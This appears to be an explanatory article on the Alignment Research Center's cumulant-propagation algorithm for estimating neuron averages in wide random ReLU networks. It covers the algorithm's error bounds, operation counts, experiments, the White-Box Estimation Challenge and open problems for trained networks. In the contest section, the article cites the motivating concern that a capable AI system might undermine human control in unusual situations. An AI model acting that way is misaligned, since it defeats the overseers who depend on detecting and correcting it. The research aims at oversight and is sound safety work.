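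Wu and colleagues repair this by expanding powers of the activation as well as the activation itself. The variance is the average of σ² minus the squared average of σ, and for a Gaussian input both are one-dimensional integrals that the algorithm computes exactly. At third order, a cumulant with a repeated neuron becomes

κ(X_i, X_i, X_j) = κ(X_i², X_j) − 2 κ(X_i, X_j) κ(X_i).

Every cumulant on the right involves different neurons, so its series has small variables and truncates safely. The paper calls these quantities power cumulants.

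When K is odd, the algorithm needs a second correction to reach its target mean squared error of order N^(−K). For K = 3, fourth-order cumulants of the form κ(Z_i, Z_i, Z_j, Z_j) have size 1/N, so ignoring them would leave a squared error of order 1/N². The algorithm therefore also tracks their sum over all pairs of neurons. This single number is enough because the distribution of the random weights is rotationally invariant. For K = 1, the corresponding number is the total variance.

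Both repairs are necessary. Without them, the error in Wu and colleagues' tests stayed level as the width grew, and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

### Theorems and cost

The paper proves its guarantees for polynomial activations, a fixed number of layers and independent Gaussian weights. The mean squared error ε² may shrink as the width N grows, but no faster than some power of 1/N. Sampling reaches this error in time of order N²/ε², because it needs 1/ε² inputs and each one takes about N² operations per layer. The first theorem shows that basic cumulant propagation reaches the same error in at most the same order of time. The second shows that, when ε² is of order 1/N² or smaller, a faster version takes time of order N/ε², which is N times faster than sampling.

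The faster version produces identical output but stores the large cumulant tables in factorised form. At order 3, for example, the full table has N³ entries, or 16.8 million at width 256, while the factorised form holds the same information in on the order of N² numbers.

These guarantees have to hold for every ε, so they understate the gain at favourable values of ε. K must be an integer, so the factorised algorithm needs the same work for an error of N^(−2.1) as for one of N^(−3). At N^(−3), sampling takes on the order of N⁵ operations and the factorised algorithm N³, a gain of a factor of N².

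The table gives the leading term of the operation count for ReLU networks. It also shows how the error scales with depth L and width N, based on a conjecture by Wu and colleagues that the normalised error is at most a constant times (L/N)^K.

| Method | Conjectured error, up to a constant | Operations, basic | Operations, factorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | L/N | 4N²L | – |
| K = 2 | (L/N)² | 7N³L | – |
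| K = 3 | (L/N)³ | 2.3N⁴L | 30N³L² |
| K = 4 | (L/N)⁴ | 1.25N⁵L | 24N⁴L² |
| Sampling, m inputs | 1/m (exact) | 2N²L·m | – |

Running K = 2 takes about as much computation as sampling 3.5N inputs. With that many inputs, sampling has an error of order 1/N, whereas K = 2 has an error of order 1/N² at fixed depth.

Factorisation reduces computation by a factor of N but makes it grow with the square of the depth. Based on the leading and next-to-leading terms, factorised third-order propagation at width 256 takes less computation than the basic version up to about 27 layers, and more beyond that.

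The experiments use the ReLU, but the proofs don't cover it. The ReLU has infinitely many Hermite terms because of its kink, and bounding their sum is analytically difficult. Wu and colleagues expect the theorems to extend to general activations with additional effort.

### Experiments on random ReLU networks

The tests covered widths from 4 to 256, 2 to 12 hidden layers, and K from 1 to 4, with five random networks for each setting. About 17 billion samples per network served as the ground truth.

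With 4 hidden layers of width 256, the best versions beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the operations. With 2 hidden layers, the factorised versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000. With 8 hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random draws, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of at most about 10.

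In wide networks, the error closely followed the predicted N^(−K) scaling. In narrow ones, raising K sometimes made the estimate worse, particularly when the network was deep. Raising K helps only if the cumulants shrink from one order to the next, and in a narrow network they may not. The method is exact with one hidden layer, where the neurons' inputs are exactly Gaussian.

Results for GELU and tanh networks were qualitatively similar. The tanh networks needed random offsets because without them the symmetry of tanh makes every average zero, leaving nothing to estimate. For these smooth activations, the algorithm computes each Gaussian integral numerically with 100 evaluation points.

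In GPU running time, the method beat sampling for 2 hidden layers but did less well overall than its operation counts suggest. Wu and colleagues attribute this mainly to unoptimised code for a small share of the operations, and they expect better engineering to close most of the gap.

The method's clearest advantage over sampling was in estimating the probabilities of rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU layer of a 4-layer network with a threshold that outputs 1 when the neuron's input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a probability. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, third-order propagation estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. Sampling with the same computation almost always finds no such event, and when it does find one, it greatly overestimates the probability. The method was more accurate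 than every alternative down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/5,695, though at the smallest ones no method did much better than guessing zero.

One alternative estimated the mean and variance of the threshold's input by sampling and assumed the input was Gaussian. It was less accurate than propagation, so the third cumulant matters in the tail. Another alternative also estimated the third cumulant by sampling, but it was still less accurate than propagation.

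### Error growth with depth

Sampling with m samples has a normalised error of 1/m at any depth. Cumulant propagation becomes less accurate as the depth L grows, because every ReLU layer creates new deviations from a Gaussian and later layers pass them on. In measurements at width 256, the error of order-K propagation grew roughly as L^K for large L, so doubling the depth multiplies the third-order error by about 8 and the fourth-order error by about 16. This growth matches a conjecture that is based on a heuristic analysis and has not been proved.

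As long as L/N is small, raising the order more than makes up for this growth, because each extra order multiplies the error by another factor of L/N. The benefit shrinks as the depth approaches the width. One open problem, according to Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (multilayer perceptrons, or fully connected networks), is matching sampling when the depth grows in proportion to the width. Another is the narrow-network limit, in which the width stays fixed and the permitted error goes to zero. Wu and colleagues believe that some sampling-free algorithm has an error that doesn't grow with depth, but they leave finding one to future work.

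### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, turned this problem into a public contest. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) explain that they ultimately want to know whether a highly capable AI system would undermine human control in unusual situations. Running the system on many test inputs may not reveal this, so they want methods that work from its weights, and they are starting with random networks.

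Contestants submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and returns the average activation of each neuron in the last layer. Any method is allowed, including sampling. A library counts the arithmetic operations, and the score is the mean squared error times the share of the operation budget used, with a floor on that share. Hilton and colleagues strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

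The warm-up round used 8 hidden layers of width 256. *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, an announcement from the contest's host, AIcrowd, lists much deeper networks for the two main phases. The last four rows of the table follow from these sizes and budgets.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 256 | 1,024 |
| Hidden layers | 32 | 16 |
| Operations allowed per network | 272 billion | 2.2 trillion |
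| Inputs that the budget can sample | about 65,000 | about 65,000 |
| Normalised error of plain sampling | 0.000015 | 0.000015 |
| (L/N)³ | 0.0020 | 0.0000038 |
| Factorised K = 3, leading cost as a multiple of the budget | 1.9 | 3.8 |

AIcrowd reports that the best-performing methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. The table suggests that this was because L/N was large. At 1/8, the ratio was eight times as large as in Wu and colleagues' 4-layer experiments at width 256, which made the conjectured third-order error 512 times as large. The conjecture's unknown constant would have to be below about 0.008 for third-order propagation to match plain sampling. The published algorithm did not fit the budget anyway.

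Entrants' measurements also suggest this. *A technique census of Phase 1*, an August survey of the published entries, cites a test of the organisers' algorithm at different depths. Going from second to third order reduced the error 46-fold at 4 layers but only 1.3-fold at 32, where the third-order estimate was also unstable. At 32 layers, fourth order used up 122 gigabytes of memory. One entrant traced part of the problem to errors in the layer means. Near the usual random initialisation, such an error reaches the next layer at about its full size, so the errors accumulate across all 32 layers.

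The strongest published entries in that phase used refined forms of sampling. Many relied on the fact that doubling the input to a ReLU network without offsets doubles its output, so they could average over the input's length with an exact formula and sample only its direction. Some spread the directions evenly with a fixed geometric design. Others used a quick Gaussian estimate to find neurons that are almost always on or off, and concentrated the samples on the rest. The survey covers only published entries, and the teams at the top of the public leaderboard had published nothing.

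For Phase 2 the organisers made the networks wider and shallower, explicitly to help methods like cumulant propagation, though they still expected depth to be a challenge at 16 layers. L/N fell to 1/64, which reduced (L/N)³ by a factor of 512, while the budget still allowed about 65,000 samples.

Submissions closed on 17 October 2026. AIcrowd ranks teams for prizes by re-running their chosen submissions on new random networks, so public leaderboard standings from before the close are provisional. An entrant's forum post gave 15 November as the date for announcing the winners.

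They do suggest that the change of shape reversed the Phase 1 result. In September, an entrant in around tenth place published a third-order method (forum post headed 504aldo, in *Everything we tried*). It scored about 200 times better than sampling, and its mean squared error was about 185 times lower than that of the organisers' K = 2 example. The entrant first rearranged the matrix products, which reduced the computation without changing the estimate, and then compressed the contributions of the earliest layers.

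Keeping only the deviations from a Gaussian created in the latest four or five layers, and dropping those from earlier layers, raised the error by a factor of 6 to 14. The leading teams were more accurate and used less compute, but 504aldo did not know their methods.

The contest has a separate prize for ideas, worth $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2, which the organisers award at their discretion. According to Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), methods that rely heavily on sampling or finely tuned constants are of less interest, so this prize may go to a different kind of method from the one with the best score.

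### Trained networks

Cumulant propagation relies on random weights. Its truncation is accurate because sums of many randomly weighted activations are close to Gaussian and different neurons are nearly uncorrelated. Training can destroy both properties, for example when a large gradient step makes many weight vectors nearly parallel.

Training can also make a network's output depend heavily on a particular high-order cumulant. Suppose that three activations each take the values +1 and −1 equally often, and that their product is always +1. Each pair is independent, so the means and covariances are the same as for three independent signs. A ReLU that computes max(s − 2, 0), where s is the sum of the three, is active only when all of them are +1. This happens a quarter of the time, compared with an eighth for independent signs. An estimate based only on means and covariances gives the same value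 in both cases, so it must be wrong for at least one of them.

With 20 such signs, the cumulants match the independent case through order 19 and first differ at order 20. A random network almost never produces such an arrangement, but training can if it lowers the loss. The Alignment Research Center gives the same reason in general terms, saying that specific higher-order deviations can matter much more in a trained network and that the algorithm would need a way to identify which ones to track. Raising K for all neurons is not practical, because the amount of computation grows by a factor of N with each order.

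Wu and colleagues also tested the method for training. Using a K = 2 estimate of the loss, they trained a network of width 8 to copy a random network of width 16, both with 4 hidden layers. The student learned, but performed slightly worse than with ordinary stochastic gradient descent using similar compute per step. One possible reason is that the estimate's guarantees weaken as training moves the weights away from their random values. Another is that the errors of a deterministic estimate can persist from step to step, whereas sampling errors change and partly average out.

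Second-order methods, which propagate means and covariances, have had some success on networks whose weights are not random. In 2022, Fischer and colleagues used one to train small models on tasks such as handwritten digit recognition, with separate input statistics for each class. These methods require either a formula for the input distribution or summary statistics of the inputs, and both are hard to get for natural text. Wu and colleagues list empirical inputs, which are available only as examples, as another open problem.

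For trained networks, the center plans to start from the random case and update the estimate as training proceeds. Each gradient step would also update "advice" specifying which unusual cumulants the algorithm should track. One candidate for this advice is a description of the weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, which would separate the structure added by training from the remaining randomness. The center has not worked out this update step and expects it to be much harder than the random case.
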